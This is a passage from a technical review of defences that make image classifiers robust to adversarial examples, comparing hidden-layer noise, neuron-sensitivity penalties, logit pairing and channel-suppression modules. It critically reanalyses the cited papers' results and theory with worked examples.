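The score for the first collection is the mean corruption error, which divides a network's errors by those of a baseline. A network that gets 20% of the blurred images wrong where the baseline gets 25% wrong scores 80 for blur. The score for the second collection is the flip rate, which measures how often the predicted class changes between neighbouring frames, again relative to the baseline. Lower is better for both. ANP beat the other defences by almost 6 points on the first measure and almost 30 on the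 second. PGD adversarial training did poorly on both, and all the rival defences changed their predictions more often than an undefended network.

Part of the lead on the first measure must come from clean accuracy, because a network that makes fewer mistakes on clean images will usually make fewer on slightly blurred ones. The large gap in flip rates is harder to attribute to clean accuracy, because a network that keeps giving the same wrong answer never flips.

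Liu and colleagues also moved 100 images along random perpendicular directions until the label changed and recorded the shortest distance for each image. The average was 29.5 for ordinary training, 42.2 for PGD adversarial training and 47.4 for ANP. ANP was thus the most robust in random directions, but it was much less robust than PGD adversarial training against the PGD attack, which follows the gradient. Its noise seems to have made the network smoother in most directions without protecting it enough in the worst ones, much as Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa's noise did in their two-layer network.

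### Which layers need the noise

ANP can add noise to any set of layers, so Liu and colleagues could test where the noise is useful. They ran four kinds of experiment on the VGG-16 and measured adversarial robustness in all of them with white-box FGSM at epsilon 8. The rankings of layers are therefore based on a one-step attack.

Liu and colleagues first trained networks with noise in groups of layers. When the group started at the input, robustness rose as the noise was extended through the first four layers, then stopped improving. When the group started at the deepest layer, robustness rose as more layers were added, especially once they included the shallow ones, but clean accuracy fell. Perturbing every layer was worse than perturbing the first four, and they used four layers from then on.

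They next put noise in pairs of layers. With the first layer fixed, the best partner was the fourth. With the seventh fixed, it was the thirteenth, the deepest they tried. They credit both results to the strong contribution of the shallow layers, but the second result is evidence against this. Every partner they tested for the seventh layer was at least as deep as the seventh, so if shallow layers always mattered more, the eighth should have been a better partner than the thirteenth. The results fit better with noise in neighbouring layers being partly redundant, because a perturbation in one layer soon becomes a perturbation in the next.

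When noise was added to one layer at a time, robustness fell steadily as the noisy layer moved deeper. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) reports a similar pattern for random noise, which worked better in one of the first three layers than in later ones. However, that study retrained only the layers after the noise, so placing the noise earlier also let more of the network adapt.

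Liu and colleagues gave every layer the same amount of noise, which is a problem for all these comparisons because the layers differ greatly in size. In the usual CIFAR-10 version of VGG-16, the first convolution produces 65,536 values per image and the thirteenth 2,048. If the amount is the noise's Euclidean length, each value in the thirteenth layer gets about 5.7 times as much noise on average as each value in the first. If it is a limit on the noise in each value, the first layer's noise can be up to 5.7 times as long as the thirteenth's. Either way, a layer could do badly because its noise was too strong or too weak, and ruling this out would require a separate search for the best strength at each layer.

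Batch normalisation, a standard component of these networks, subtracts a stored mean from each channel and divides by a stored standard deviation. In the fourth experiment, Liu and colleagues took a network trained with ANP and, without further training, replaced the stored values in one layer with those from an ordinary network. Robustness dropped most when they did this in shallow layers.

This test is weak evidence of where the robustness comes from. The stored values describe one network's activations and can be badly wrong for another's. If a channel has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, an activation of 12 becomes 1 after normalisation. If the other network's mean of 4 and standard deviation of 1 are used instead, it becomes 8. An error like this in a shallow layer affects all the later ones, so it would probably reduce accuracy on clean images too. Comparing the drop in clean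 accuracy with the drop in accuracy on adversarial examples would show how much of the damage was specific to robustness.

Testing with FGSM adds another uncertainty. Noise in the shallow layers closely resembles a change to the image, and when the noise is computed in few steps, it resembles the single-step change that FGSM makes. Some of the shallow layers' advantage could therefore come from similarity between the training noise and the test attack. PGD results for each choice of layers would show whether the ranking holds.

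### The theorem about shallow layers

Liu and colleagues' theoretical case for shallow layers relies on the bound from the first section, which limits how far hidden noise can move the output. The printed version multiplies the weight matrices before taking the norm, which is wrong for a ReLU network. The function $|x|$ is a counterexample. Two neurons take $x$ and $-x$, each applies a ReLU, and the output is their sum. The product of the weight matrices is zero, so the printed bound allows no change in the output, but moving $x$ from 1 to 1.1 changes it by 0.1.

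Taking the norm of each matrix separately repairs it. If noise $r_l$ enters just before the matrix $W_l$, then

$$\|F_r(x)-F(x)\|\le\sum_{l=1}^{L}\|W_L\|\cdots\|W_l\|\,\|r_l\|$$

If three layers each have norm 2 and noise of length $\rho$, the terms are $8\rho$, $4\rho$ and $2\rho$ from shallowest to deepest. This fits Liu and colleagues' claim that shallow layers have more influence. But if each norm is 0.5, the terms are $0.125\rho$, $0.25\rho$ and $0.5\rho$, so the deepest layer has the largest term.

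Trained networks often have norms above 1, as in the AlexNet bounds of Szegedy and colleagues, so the first case may be more realistic. But it ranks only the upper limits, and the actual effects can rank differently. Noise in a shallow layer can have a limit of $8\rho$ but an actual effect of $\rho$ if the later matrices shrink vectors in its direction, while noise in the deepest layer has its full effect of $2\rho$.

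The theorem's bound also concerns only one network, with its noise on and off. Liu and colleagues describe the bound's two sides as a network trained with ANP and one trained without it, but both sides contain the same weights. ANP switches the noise off before testing, so the bound doesn't compare the two networks that would be tested. Even if noise in shallow layers does move the output most, training with that noise may not give the most protection.

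### What Liu and colleagues leave open

Liu and colleagues point out that users of their method must choose the layers and the amount of noise by hand, and that every chosen layer gets the same amount. They would prefer an algorithm that adapts to each layer's behaviour. Sensitive Neuron Stabilizing, a separate method by several of the same researchers, acts on the deep layers instead.

They conclude that noise in shallow layers improves robustness and noise in deep layers reduces it. Their experiments show a less sharp contrast, since robustness in the group experiment rose even as noise spread from the deepest layer upwards. They do not explain the difference between layers and write that its reasons "remain unclear".

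## Penalising the neurons that change most under attack

Adversarial Noise Propagation gives every neuron in a chosen layer the same treatment. Sensitive Neuron Stabilizing works on individual neurons instead. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, picked out the neurons whose output changes most under attack, and then trained the network to keep them steady. (Their first author is not the Zhang behind TRADES.)

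### Neuron sensitivity

The sensitivity of neuron $m$ in layer $l$ is its average change over $N$ pairs of clean and attacked images:

$$\sigma_l^m=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\|F_l^m(x_i)-F_l^m(x_i')\big\|_1$$

Here $F_l^m(x_i)$ is the neuron's output for the clean image, and $x_i'$ is the attacked copy. Since a neuron is a whole channel, the norm sums the absolute differences at every position. A layer's sensitive neurons are those with the highest $\sigma$, usually the top 10%.

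A neuron with large activations can have a high sensitivity even if the attack changes it by only a small fraction. The sensitivity ratio corrects for this by dividing the change by the size of the clean activations $h$:

$$\frac{\|h-h'\|_1}{\|h\|_1}$$

In the following example, two neurons respond to two images.

| | Change, image 1 | Change, image 2 | Sensitivity | Mean clean size | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
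| Neuron A | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 0.10 |
| Neuron B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.20 |

Neuron A is the more sensitive of the two, but neuron B changes twice as much relative to its usual output. This relative change, unlike the sensitivity, doesn't depend on the overall scale of a layer's activations. Sensitive Neuron Stabilizing selects and penalises neurons by their sensitivity, so it tends to select neurons with large activations.

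### Whether sensitive neurons cause the errors

Zhang and colleagues compared the sensitive neurons with the neurons that contribute most to the wrong answer. In the last hidden layer, they measured a neuron's contribution to class $y$ as its output on the attacked image multiplied by the weight that connects it to that class:

$$\varphi=F_{L-1}^m(x')\cdot W_{my}$$

For each class that an attack aimed at, the 20 most important neurons overlapped heavily with the 20 most sensitive ones. On CIFAR-10, the mean rank correlation between neurons' sensitivity and importance was 0.428, which is moderate. One ranking accounts for about 18% (0.428²) of the variation in the other.

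Some of this agreement follows from how the measures are defined. A neuron with low activation on the clean image and high activation on the attacked one has a large change, and it also has a large value of $F(x')$ in the formula for importance. A targeted attack also raises the score of the target class, most directly by increasing the activation of neurons with large weights for that class. The overlap confirms that the attack changes the neurons we would expect, but it doesn't show that stabilising them would stop the attack, which could then use other neurons.

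The same caution applies to the output layer, where the most sensitive unit was always the one for the target class. A targeted attack has to raise that unit, so this result is expected, although Zhang and colleagues say it uncovers the essence of targeted attacks.

They also compared the sensitive neurons for different target classes, using 9,000 attacked images per class. They concluded that attacks exploit the same weak neurons in shallow layers but different ones in deep layers. Their supplementary lists for attacks aimed at airplane and automobile, the first two classes of CIFAR-10, overlap as follows.

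| Layer of VGG-16 | Sensitive neurons listed per class | Shared by both classes |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 6 | 6 |
| conv4 | 12 | 10 |
| conv7 | 25 | 21 |
| conv11 | 50 | 49 |
| conv13 | 50 | 10 |

The overlap is almost complete in the eleventh convolution but only 20% in the thirteenth, so it does not fade gradually with depth. Two random sets of 50 from the thirteenth layer's 512 neurons would share about five, or 10%. The overlap in the eleventh may be so high because only a few of its 512 channels are ever active. Those channels would then rank as the most sensitive under any attack, and the ranking would mostly reflect which channels are active.

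In the suppression experiment, Zhang and colleagues multiplied the outputs of the top 10% of sensitive neurons in an ordinary VGG-16 by a factor $\beta$, which they lowered from 1. Accuracy under attack rose to a peak at about $\beta=0.85$, while accuracy on clean images fell sharply. At about $\beta=0.7$, both collapsed. They concluded that sensitive neurons carry both information the network needs and the weakness that the attack uses.

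If the reductions apply in every layer, they compound, which would help explain why scaling down a tenth of the neurons by 30% causes such an abrupt collapse. A signal that passes through sensitive neurons in all 13 convolutions keeps 12% of its strength at $\beta=0.85$ and 1% at $\beta=0.7$. Scaling down any set of strongly active neurons this much would probably hurt clean accuracy too, so the damage isn't specific to sensitive neurons. The early rise in robustness depends on which network was used to build the attacked images, because images built on the original network lose some of their effect on any altered copy, as in a transfer attack.

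PGD adversarial training provides better evidence, because it makes a network more robust without using sensitivity. Zhang and colleagues compared a VGG-16 trained this way with an ordinary one. In the layers they plotted, almost all neurons in the adversarially trained network were less sensitive to PGD, and the gap was largest for the top 10%. This fits the idea that robust networks have steadier neurons, but smaller activations would produce the same pattern, and only the ratio could distinguish the two explanations.

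As printed, their result for fog contradicts the idea that less sensitive networks are more accurate, though the paper cites it as confirmation. On foggy images, most layers of the adversarially trained network were more sensitive than those of the ordinary one, yet the paper gives the accuracies of the ordinary and adversarially trained networks as 33.64% and 55.64% "respectively". These figures are probably the wrong way round, since Liu and colleagues also found that adversarially trained networks cope badly with common corruptions. Swapping the figures would make the fog result support the idea.

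### Why the sensitivity ratio rises after a ReLU

Zhang and colleagues also found that the sensitivity ratio tends to be higher after a ReLU than before it, and concluded that ReLU layers amplify the error. But a ReLU cannot amplify the error in absolute terms, because it never moves two values further apart.

Suppose two neurons have pre-activations (values before the ReLU) of (−3, 1), and an attack raises each by 0.5. Before the ReLU, the change has an L1 norm of 1 and the clean values have an L1 norm of 4, so the ratio is 0.25. After the ReLU, the clean activations are (0, 1) and the attacked ones are (0, 1.5), so the ratio is 0.5. The ratio doubles even though the change halves, because the clean norm in the denominator falls from 4 to 1.

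With pre-activations of (3, −1) and the same attack, the ratio falls from 0.25 to 0.17. The ratio rises when the ReLU removes a larger share of the clean values than of the change, and falls when it removes a smaller share. It can rise by any amount without a change in the network's behaviour. A neuron at −30 is switched off just as it is at −3, so the next layer receives the same activations. But with (−30, 1), the ratio before the ReLU is only 0.03, so the apparent amplification grows from twofold to more than fifteenfold.

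The ratio after the ReLU is still meaningful because it compares the error with the signal the next layer receives. The ratio before the ReLU counts large negative values as signal, even though the ReLU then sets them to zero. A higher ratio after the ReLU therefore doesn't mean the ReLU adds error, and replacing it with another function would not necessarily help.

### Sensitive Neuron Stabilizing

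The method, SNS for short, adds the change in the sensitive neurons to the training loss:

$$L_{\text{sns}}(x,x')=\sum_{l\in S}\;\sum_{m\in\Omega_l}\big\|F_l^m(x)-F_l^m(x')\big\|_1$$

$S$ is the set of chosen layers and $\Omega_l$ the set of sensitive neurons in layer $l$. A plain version combines this penalty with the usual loss on clean images. The full version combines it with the adversarial training loss:

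$$L_{\text{adv}}(x,x',y)+\lambda\,L_{\text{sns}}(x,x')$$

Training goes as follows:

1. Take an ordinary trained network and build a PGD-attacked copy of every training image.
2. Compute each neuron's sensitivity on these pairs and select the top 10% in each chosen layer.
3. Freeze the layers shallower than the chosen ones.
4. Fine-tune the remaining layers on the combined loss, one mini-batch at a time.

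The chosen layers are conv8 to conv13 for VGG-16, with $\lambda=5$, and conv3 to conv5 for AlexNet, with $\lambda=6$. The set of sensitive neurons stays fixed during training, although which neurons are most sensitive may change as the weights do. Zhang and colleagues considered reselecting the neurons at every iteration but left the problem of the extra computation to future work.

The printed algorithm also builds the attacked images only once, before training. A network trained on these alone would learn to resist attacks on its earlier weights, not its current ones. Zhang and colleagues report robust accuracies against fresh white-box attacks, which suggests that they did renew the images during training.

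The fine-tuning seems to start from an ordinary network rather than an adversarially trained one, though Zhang and colleagues don't say so outright. Their algorithm lists the ordinary network as its input. Neurons in the shallow layers also still had high sensitivities after training, which they attribute to those layers being held fixed. In an adversarially trained network, the shallow layers would have had low sensitivities from the start.

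The first seven convolutions of the finished VGG-16 have therefore had no adversarial training. They pass on a perturbation exactly as an undefended network would, so any defence must come from the six deeper convolutions and the classifier. Freezing the first seven also saves computation, and Zhang and colleagues say that SNS needs far fewer epochs than PGD adversarial training.

They chose the layers by trying sets of different sizes, always starting from the deep end, and conv8 to conv13 did best. Liu and colleagues did nearly the opposite, choosing the four shallowest layers for their noise. But each extra layer in this experiment was both penalised and made trainable, so we can't tell whether penalising shallow layers does harm or whether retraining them does.

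Changing which layers were penalised also changed the strength of the penalty. The norm sums over all positions in a channel, and in the usual CIFAR-10 version of the network a channel has 1,024 positions in conv1 but only four in conv13. The top 10% of neurons therefore contribute about 6,100 values to the penalty in conv1 and about 200 in conv13. With one $\lambda$ for all layers, the shallow layers can easily dominate the sum, and a set that includes them might do badly only because its penalty is too strong. Zhang and colleagues also chose the layers using the plain version of the loss, then used the same layers for the adversarial version.

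In their conclusion, they write that layers contribute differently to robustness and that a separate coefficient for each would be better. They also call their way of selecting layers naive.

### The size of the gain

The table shows a VGG-16's accuracies on CIFAR-10, from the first version of the paper. Adversarial logit pairing applies a similar penalty to the network's output.

| Training | Clean (%) | FGSM (%) | PGD (%) |
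|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.2 | 4.9 | 0.0 |
| Plain loss, penalty on all neurons | 90.7 | 35.3 | 9.3 |
| Plain loss, penalty on sensitive neurons | 91.3 | 42.7 | 17.0 |
| PGD adversarial training | 85.2 | 47.0 | 46.0 |
| Adversarial logit pairing | – | 46.8 | 44.8 |
| SNS with adversarial training | 87.2 | 49.2 | 48.5 |

The penalty is a poor substitute for adversarial training. With the penalty alone, the network kept 42.7% accuracy under a one-step attack but only 17.0% under PGD. Adding the penalty to adversarial training raised accuracy by 2.4 points under PGD and 2.1 points on clean images. Improving both is a good sign, because a method that only traded one for the other, as changing $\beta$ in TRADES does, would have lowered one of them.

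A later version of the paper reports lower figures but a similar lead. SNS had 39.6% accuracy under PGD, against 37.4% for PGD adversarial training. Accuracy was 37.9% with the penalty on all neurons and 35.5% with it on a random 10% of neurons, averaged over three selections. With 10,000 test images, each figure has a sampling error of about half a point, so the 2.2-point lead is unlikely to come from the choice of test images alone, but it could come from differences between training runs.

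Zhang and colleagues attribute the two control results to insensitive neurons, which they say add meaningless gradients that harm training. If so, penalising all neurons should have done worse than penalising a random 10%, because it includes every insensitive one, but it did 2.4 points better. The results also don't rise or fall steadily with the number of neurons penalised. They are 37.4% with no penalty, 35.5% with a penalty on a random 10%, and 37.9% with a penalty on all neurons.

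One possible explanation is that the first figure isn't comparable with the others. PGD adversarial training normally updates every layer, whereas SNS starts from an ordinary network and freezes its shallow layers. If freezing loses a few points, penalising random neurons could recover some of them, penalising all neurons more, and penalising sensitive neurons more still. The true effect of the penalty would then be larger than 2.2 points. The missing control would fine-tune the same deep layers using adversarial training with $\lambda$ set to zero.

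On a 200-class subset of ImageNet with AlexNet, the first version reports a similar gain.

| Training | Clean (%) | FGSM (%) | PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57.7 | 13.9 | 10.5 |
| Plain loss, penalty on sensitive neurons | 59.1 | 16.5 | 13.2 |
| PGD adversarial training | 55.1 | 27.8 | 26.4 |
| SNS with adversarial training | 56.4 | 30.7 | 28.5 |

SNS was again ahead by about two points under PGD and one on clean images. It also led by about two to three points on both datasets under two targeted attacks. One takes a single step towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability, and the other is iterative and uses momentum.

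The attacks in these two tables are weak, however. PGD started from the clean image and took ten steps, each a tenth of epsilon, so a pixel reaches the edge of its allowed range only if all ten steps go in the same direction. Mądry and colleagues used longer steps, which let a pixel reach the edge even after a step in the wrong direction. On the adversarially trained VGG-16, PGD lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points more than FGSM did, whereas Mądry and colleagues found a difference of ten points. The ordinary AlexNet also kept 10.5% accuracy at an epsilon of 8, though a strong white-box attack should bring an undefended network close to zero.

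A weak attack makes every network in the table look more robust than it is, so it doesn't necessarily favour SNS. But a network can lower a penalty on the difference between clean and attacked activations by making the training attack ineffective, for example by making the gradient less useful. Adversarial logit pairing, which uses a similar penalty, shows how much a stronger attack can change the measured robustness.

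### Penalising only the output

Adversarial logit pairing ignores the hidden layers and compares only the logits, the raw class scores before the network turns them into probabilities. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, added the penalty to the adversarial training loss $J$:

$$J(\theta)+\lambda\,\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big\|f(x_i)-f(x_i')\big\|_2^2$$

where $f$ gives the logits and $m$ is the number of images in the mini-batch. They expected it to guide the network towards better internal representations, and reported the best defence yet against PGD. Compared with SNS, the penalty has one clear advantage, which is that it ignores hidden changes that later layers would remove anyway.

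Logit pairing has the same weakness over scale. If the logits are (4, 1) for a clean image and (2, 3) for its attacked copy, the squared distance is 8. Halving the weights of the last layer halves all the logits and cuts the distance to 2, but the network still misclassifies the attacked image. *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019) argues that logit pairing acts largely as a penalty on the size of the logits. The adversarial training loss, which is typically about ten times as large as the pairing term, already pushes the attacked logits towards the correct class.

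Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, reduced the accuracy of a network trained with the method to 0.6%. They used a white-box targeted attack, the setting in which Kannan and colleagues had claimed the method was robust.

A second re-evaluation had more favourable results for adversarial logit pairing. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) tested it along with two other methods from Kannan and colleagues' paper that need less computation and no attacked images. One pairs the logits of clean images with each other, and the other penalises large logits. These two methods made it harder for a gradient attack to find adversarial examples but provided no actual robustness. Mosbach and colleagues found that adversarial logit pairing may provide some robustness,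 especially in combination with adversarial training, but the gain was much smaller than Kannan and colleagues had claimed. The outcome of a PGD test also depended heavily on the attack's settings.

The logit pairing result in Zhang and colleagues' table fits this assessment. Logit pairing with a full share of PGD training was 1.3 points less robust than PGD adversarial training alone. Its 44.8% accuracy under attack doesn't contradict the 0.6% that Engstrom and colleagues reported, because they attacked a different network, but neither result suggests that the pairing term adds much.

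SNS may hold up better than logit pairing under stronger attacks, because it penalises several layers and kept its lead in the later version, where every comparable PGD figure was lower. Running PGD with more and larger steps and several random starts, or running AutoAttack, would test this with little compute. A two-point lead could easily disappear under either attack.

### Suppressing channels at test time

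A sensitivity penalty applies only during training. Another group of methods also works at test time, rescaling the channels of a hidden layer for each image.

The idea comes from comparing ordinary and adversarially trained networks channel by channel. In *CIFS*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) sorted the channels of the last hidden layer by their weights for the correct class. Some channels support that class and others count against it. On attacked images, the adversarially trained network had stronger activations in the supporting channels and weaker ones in the opposing channels, so its activations stayed closer to those for clean images. Sensitivity does not reflect this distinction, because a channel that an attack raises by 0.5 has the same sensitivity whether it supports the correct class or a wrong one.

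Channel-wise Activation Suppressing (CAS), which Bai, Zeng and colleagues introduced in 2021, estimates which channels are likely to mislead the network on each image and weakens them. CIFS similarly adjusts channels by their importance. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) retested both methods with the original code and recommended settings. The table gives their results for ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10 with PGD adversarial training. The last row is their own method, A3.

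| Module | Clean (%) | PGD, 20 steps (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 49.1 | 44.3 |
| CAS | 82.5 | 50.0 | 43.4 |
| CIFS | 80.6 | 51.3 | 43.7 |
| A3 | 84.4 | 58.7 | 47.3 |

CAS and CIFS appear to improve robustness slightly under PGD, but under AutoAttack both are less robust than the same network without any module. They are also less accurate on clean images. Gonçalves and colleagues tested 18 combinations of dataset, network and training method, and found both modules less robust than the baseline under AutoAttack in all 18. They benefit if rival methods look weak, but such a consistent result is hard to attribute to bad luck in training.

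### Activation Amplification and Attenuation

Gonçalves and colleagues designed A3 to weaken misleading channels without removing them. The module sits after one block of the network and works in three steps:

1. It averages each channel over its positions, multiplies the result by a learned matrix, and turns each entry into a mask value $m_c$ close to 0 or 1.
2. It adds up the absolute activations in all channels ($s_1$) and in the masked channels alone ($s_2$), and computes $f=\ln(1+s_2)/\ln(1+s_1)$.
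3. It multiplies the masked channels by $1-f$ and the others by $f$.

If the activations add up to 1,000 and the masked channels account for 100 of that, $f$ is 0.67. The masked channels keep 33% of their strength and the others keep 67%. Because of the logarithm, $f$ also depends on the overall scale of the activations. If the total is 10 and the masked part is 1, the masked share is still 10%, but $f$ is only 0.29, and the module weakens the masked channels less than the rest.

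During training, the module also produces an amplified version as a bad example by reversing the sign, so that masked channels get a factor of $1+f$ and the others $2-f$. One extra loss term is the amount by which the network's error on the attacked image with attenuated activations exceeds its error with amplified activations, or zero if it doesn't. For example, errors of 0.8 and 0.5 give a term of 0.3. A second term, a form of logit pairing, pulls the attacked logits towards the clean ones and away from the amplified ones. It compares only the direction of the logits, so a network can't reduce it by shrinking them.

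A3 adds 0.27 million parameters to the 11.17 million of a ResNet-18. It raised the AutoAttack score on CIFAR-10 by 3.0 points with PGD adversarial training, 2.3 with TRADES and 1.4 with MART, another variant of adversarial training. The gains with a wide 34-layer ResNet were 3.4, 2.1 and 2.1 points. Gonçalves and colleagues say it had the best AutoAttack score under all three kinds of training, which is true on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the wide network did better with other modules under TRADES and MART.

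The gain is 9.5 points under 20-step PGD but only 3.0 points under AutoAttack. To find the source of each gain, Gonçalves and colleagues changed the module in the trained ResNet-18 at test time only.

| Module at test time | Clean (%) | PGD, 20 steps (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attenuation (the normal setting) | 84.4 | 58.7 | 47.3 |
| Switched off | 85.1 | 51.6 | 46.7 |
| Amplification | 84.2 | 50.4 | 45.9 |
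| Masked channels removed | 85.0 | 51.0 | 46.6 |
| Only masked channels kept | 32.4 | 19.7 | 15.1 |

Switching the module off lowered accuracy by 7.1 points under PGD but only 0.6 under AutoAttack. About four fifths of the AutoAttack gain therefore comes from training and doesn't need the module at test time. Most of the PGD gain does need the module, and a stronger attack can overcome that protection. This suggests that the module makes it harder for PGD to increase the loss. A 30-step attack that uses the gap between class scores supports this explanation. It reduced the A3 network's accuracy to 52.3%, while 100-step PGD left it at 57.0%. The two attacks were about equally effective on the network without a module.

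The mask is a likely cause. It adds random noise to each channel's entry and passes the sum through a very steep curve, so an entry of 1 gives a mask value above one half in 73% of draws. If this noise stays on at test time, A3 is a randomised defence, and the standard form of AutoAttack doesn't average gradients over noise draws. When Gonçalves and colleagues replaced the mask with a fixed, noise-free threshold, the gain under PGD fell from 9.5 points to 3.1, but the gain under AutoAttack fell only from 3.0 to 2.6. The AutoAttack gain is probably the safer estimate of what A3 contributes.

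Gonçalves and colleagues used three of the checks from Athalye and colleagues to look for misleading gradients. More attack steps and a larger epsilon both lowered accuracy, and the black-box attack in AutoAttack was weaker than the white-box ones. These checks can miss a weakened attack, and the gap between PGD and AutoAttack suggests that they did here. Gonçalves and colleagues did not build an adaptive attack, one designed around the defence. A simple one would compute adversarial examples with the module switched off, which removes the mask but leaves the weights unchanged, and then test them on the complete network.

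Which layer looks best for the module also depends on the attack. Gonçalves and colleagues put it after the last block and report that earlier positions are less robust. Accuracy under 20-step PGD supports this in the ResNet-18, at 58.7% for the fourth and last block and 52.1% for the first. Under AutoAttack, which is stronger, the two are almost equal, at 47.3% and 47.0%, while the second block has 46.1% and the third 44.8%. In the wide ResNet, accuracy under AutoAttack is 42.6% for the first block, 51.7% for the second and 51.6% for the third and last, so the last block has no clear advantage over the second.

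## Noise shaped by the network's response to attacks

Sensitive Neuron Stabilizing measures how much each neuron changes under attack and penalises the change. The same measurement can also guide where to add noise. In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble and colleagues recorded how a layer's activations move when attacked images replace clean ones. They trained the later layers with random noise that moves the activations in the same directions. They were also interested in the brain, where cortical neurons respond differently each time an animal sees the same picture, and it is unclear whether that variability is useful.

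### From activation changes to noise

The method has six steps:

1. Train an ordinary network and build an attacked copy of each training image.
2. Run both versions through the network and record the difference in the activations of one layer, $x'_L-x_L$.
3. Compute the covariance matrix of these differences. Its diagonal holds the variance of each neuron's change, and the other entries show which neurons change together.
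4. Multiply the matrix by a constant so that the average variance per neuron (the normalised trace) equals a chosen value.
5. Add Gaussian noise with this covariance to the layer.
6. Freeze every layer up to and including the noisy one, and retrain the rest on clean images for ten epochs.

Because the layers before the noise are frozen, training can't weaken the noise by scaling up the activations.

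Preble and colleagues compared three shapes of noise with the same average variance. Full-covariance noise uses the whole covariance matrix. Diagonal noise keeps only each neuron's own variance, so the noise is independent across neurons. Identity noise gives every neuron the same variance.

Diagonal noise is closely related to neuron sensitivity, but it doesn't account for the average change that attacks cause. A covariance measures only variation around that average, so a neuron that every attack raises by exactly 0.5 is sensitive but gets almost no noise. This could matter in practice because *Feature Statistics with Uncertainty Help Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that attacks on CIFAR-10 networks shift the mean of hidden features.

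### Why noise along attack directions can widen the margin

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and images of two classes give activations of (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Only the first neuron separates the classes. The second is always 0 in the training data, so nothing stops the network from giving it a large weight. Suppose it learns the score $h_1+3h_2$ and picks the first class when the score is positive. It classifies every clean image correctly, but an attacker only has to push (1, 0) just past (0.9, −0.3), a distance of 0.32, and most of that change is in the second neuron.

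The attacks move the two classes by (−0.1, −0.3) and (0.1, 0.3). Rescaled to an average variance of 2, the covariance of these changes is

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}0.4&1.2\\1.2&3.6\end{pmatrix}$$

With this noise, the old score is wrong 44% of the time, so retraining has to move the boundary. The score $3h_1-h_2$ avoids these errors, because a noise vector of (0.1, 0.3) changes it by 0.3 − 0.3 = 0. The table gives the best straight boundary for each shape of noise.

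| Noise | Best new score | Distance to boundary | Errors from the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full covariance | $3h_1-h_2$ | 0.95 | 0% |
| Diagonal | $h_1$ | 1.00 | 6% |
| Identity | $h_1$ | 1.00 | 24% |

All three shapes roughly triple the margin. Full-covariance noise has the advantage that it can be strong without mixing up the classes.

This only works if the attack uses a direction that the task doesn't need. If the network had learned the score $h_1$ to begin with, attacks would move along $h_1$, and full-covariance noise would put all its variance there, causing 31% errors, more than identity noise. Real attacks seem to use, at least in part, directions that the task needs. In Preble and colleagues' training curves, full-covariance noise taken from attacks gave a consistently higher loss than diagonal or identity noise, the opposite of what the two-neuron example predicts.

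In *Weight-covariance alignment for adversarially robust neural networks*, Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2021) also trained networks with noise that is stronger in some directions than in others. They learned the directions without adversarial training and aligned the noise with the classifier's weights. For a linear classifier like the one above, the weights give the direction of the attack.

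### Results by layer and by attack

The main experiments used Fashion-MNIST and a small network with three convolutional and three fully connected layers. Epsilon is on a 0-to-1 scale, so 0.10 is about 25 steps out of 255. The table shows accuracy at an epsilon of 0.10 under AutoPGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD in AutoAttack, with an average noise variance of 2. Each figure is the mean of ten runs.

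| Noisy layer | Full (%) | Diagonal (%) | Identity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 49 | 56 | 50 |
| Second convolution | 54 | 37 | 26 |

In the second layer, full-covariance noise works far better than the other types. In the first layer, diagonal noise does best, and its 56% is the highest figure in the table, so the best result at this epsilon uses no correlations. Moving identity noise from the second layer to the first gains 24 points, almost as much as replacing it with full-covariance noise in the second layer. One possible reason is that independent noise partly cancels when later convolutions sum over many positions, and noise in the first layer passes through more of them. Full-covariance noise is best in the first layer only at the largest epsilon, 0.2.

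Some of the paper's figures contradict each other. The text gives 55% for full covariance noise at an epsilon of 0.10. It gives the same figure at 0.166, along with 34% for diagonal and 24% for identity noise. But the main table gives 33%, 8% and 4% for the same three types at 0.16, and another passage gives 25% for full covariance at 0.18. The figures given for 0.166 fit the results at 0.10, so 0.166 is probably a misprint.

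The main table also compares attacks at an epsilon of 0.16:

| Attack | Full (%) | Diagonal (%) | Identity (%) | No noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPGD | 33 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| PGD | 35 | 13 | 9 | 0 |
| FGSM | 50 | 39 | 35 | 16 |
| Square Attack | 75 | 71 | 59 | 6 |

Full-covariance noise leads diagonal noise by 25 points under AutoPGD but by only 4 under the gradient-free Square Attack. Most of the gain under Square Attack comes from adding noise of any kind, and part of that gain probably doesn't reflect robustness, because noise can misdirect the attack's search, as it can with ZOO.

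### Whether the noise has to come from attacks

Preble and colleagues also computed the covariance from images with ordinary Gaussian noise added to the pixels. Under AutoPGD at an epsilon of 0.04, this covariance gave 69% accuracy, compared with 72% for the covariance computed from AutoPGD itself. At an epsilon of 0.18, it gave 33%, compared with 25%.

The toy network from the first section suggests why. If independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ enters both inputs, its covariance after layer 1 is

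$$\sigma^2\,W_1W_1^\top=\sigma^2\begin{pmatrix}5&4\\4&5\end{pmatrix}$$

The variance is $9\sigma^2$ along (1, 1) and $\sigma^2$ along (1, −1). Layer 1 has turned noise that was equally strong in every direction into noise that is strongest in the direction the layer stretches most, which is also the direction an attacker would pick. The useful part of the covariance may therefore describe how the frozen layers stretch any change, whether or not an attack causes it.

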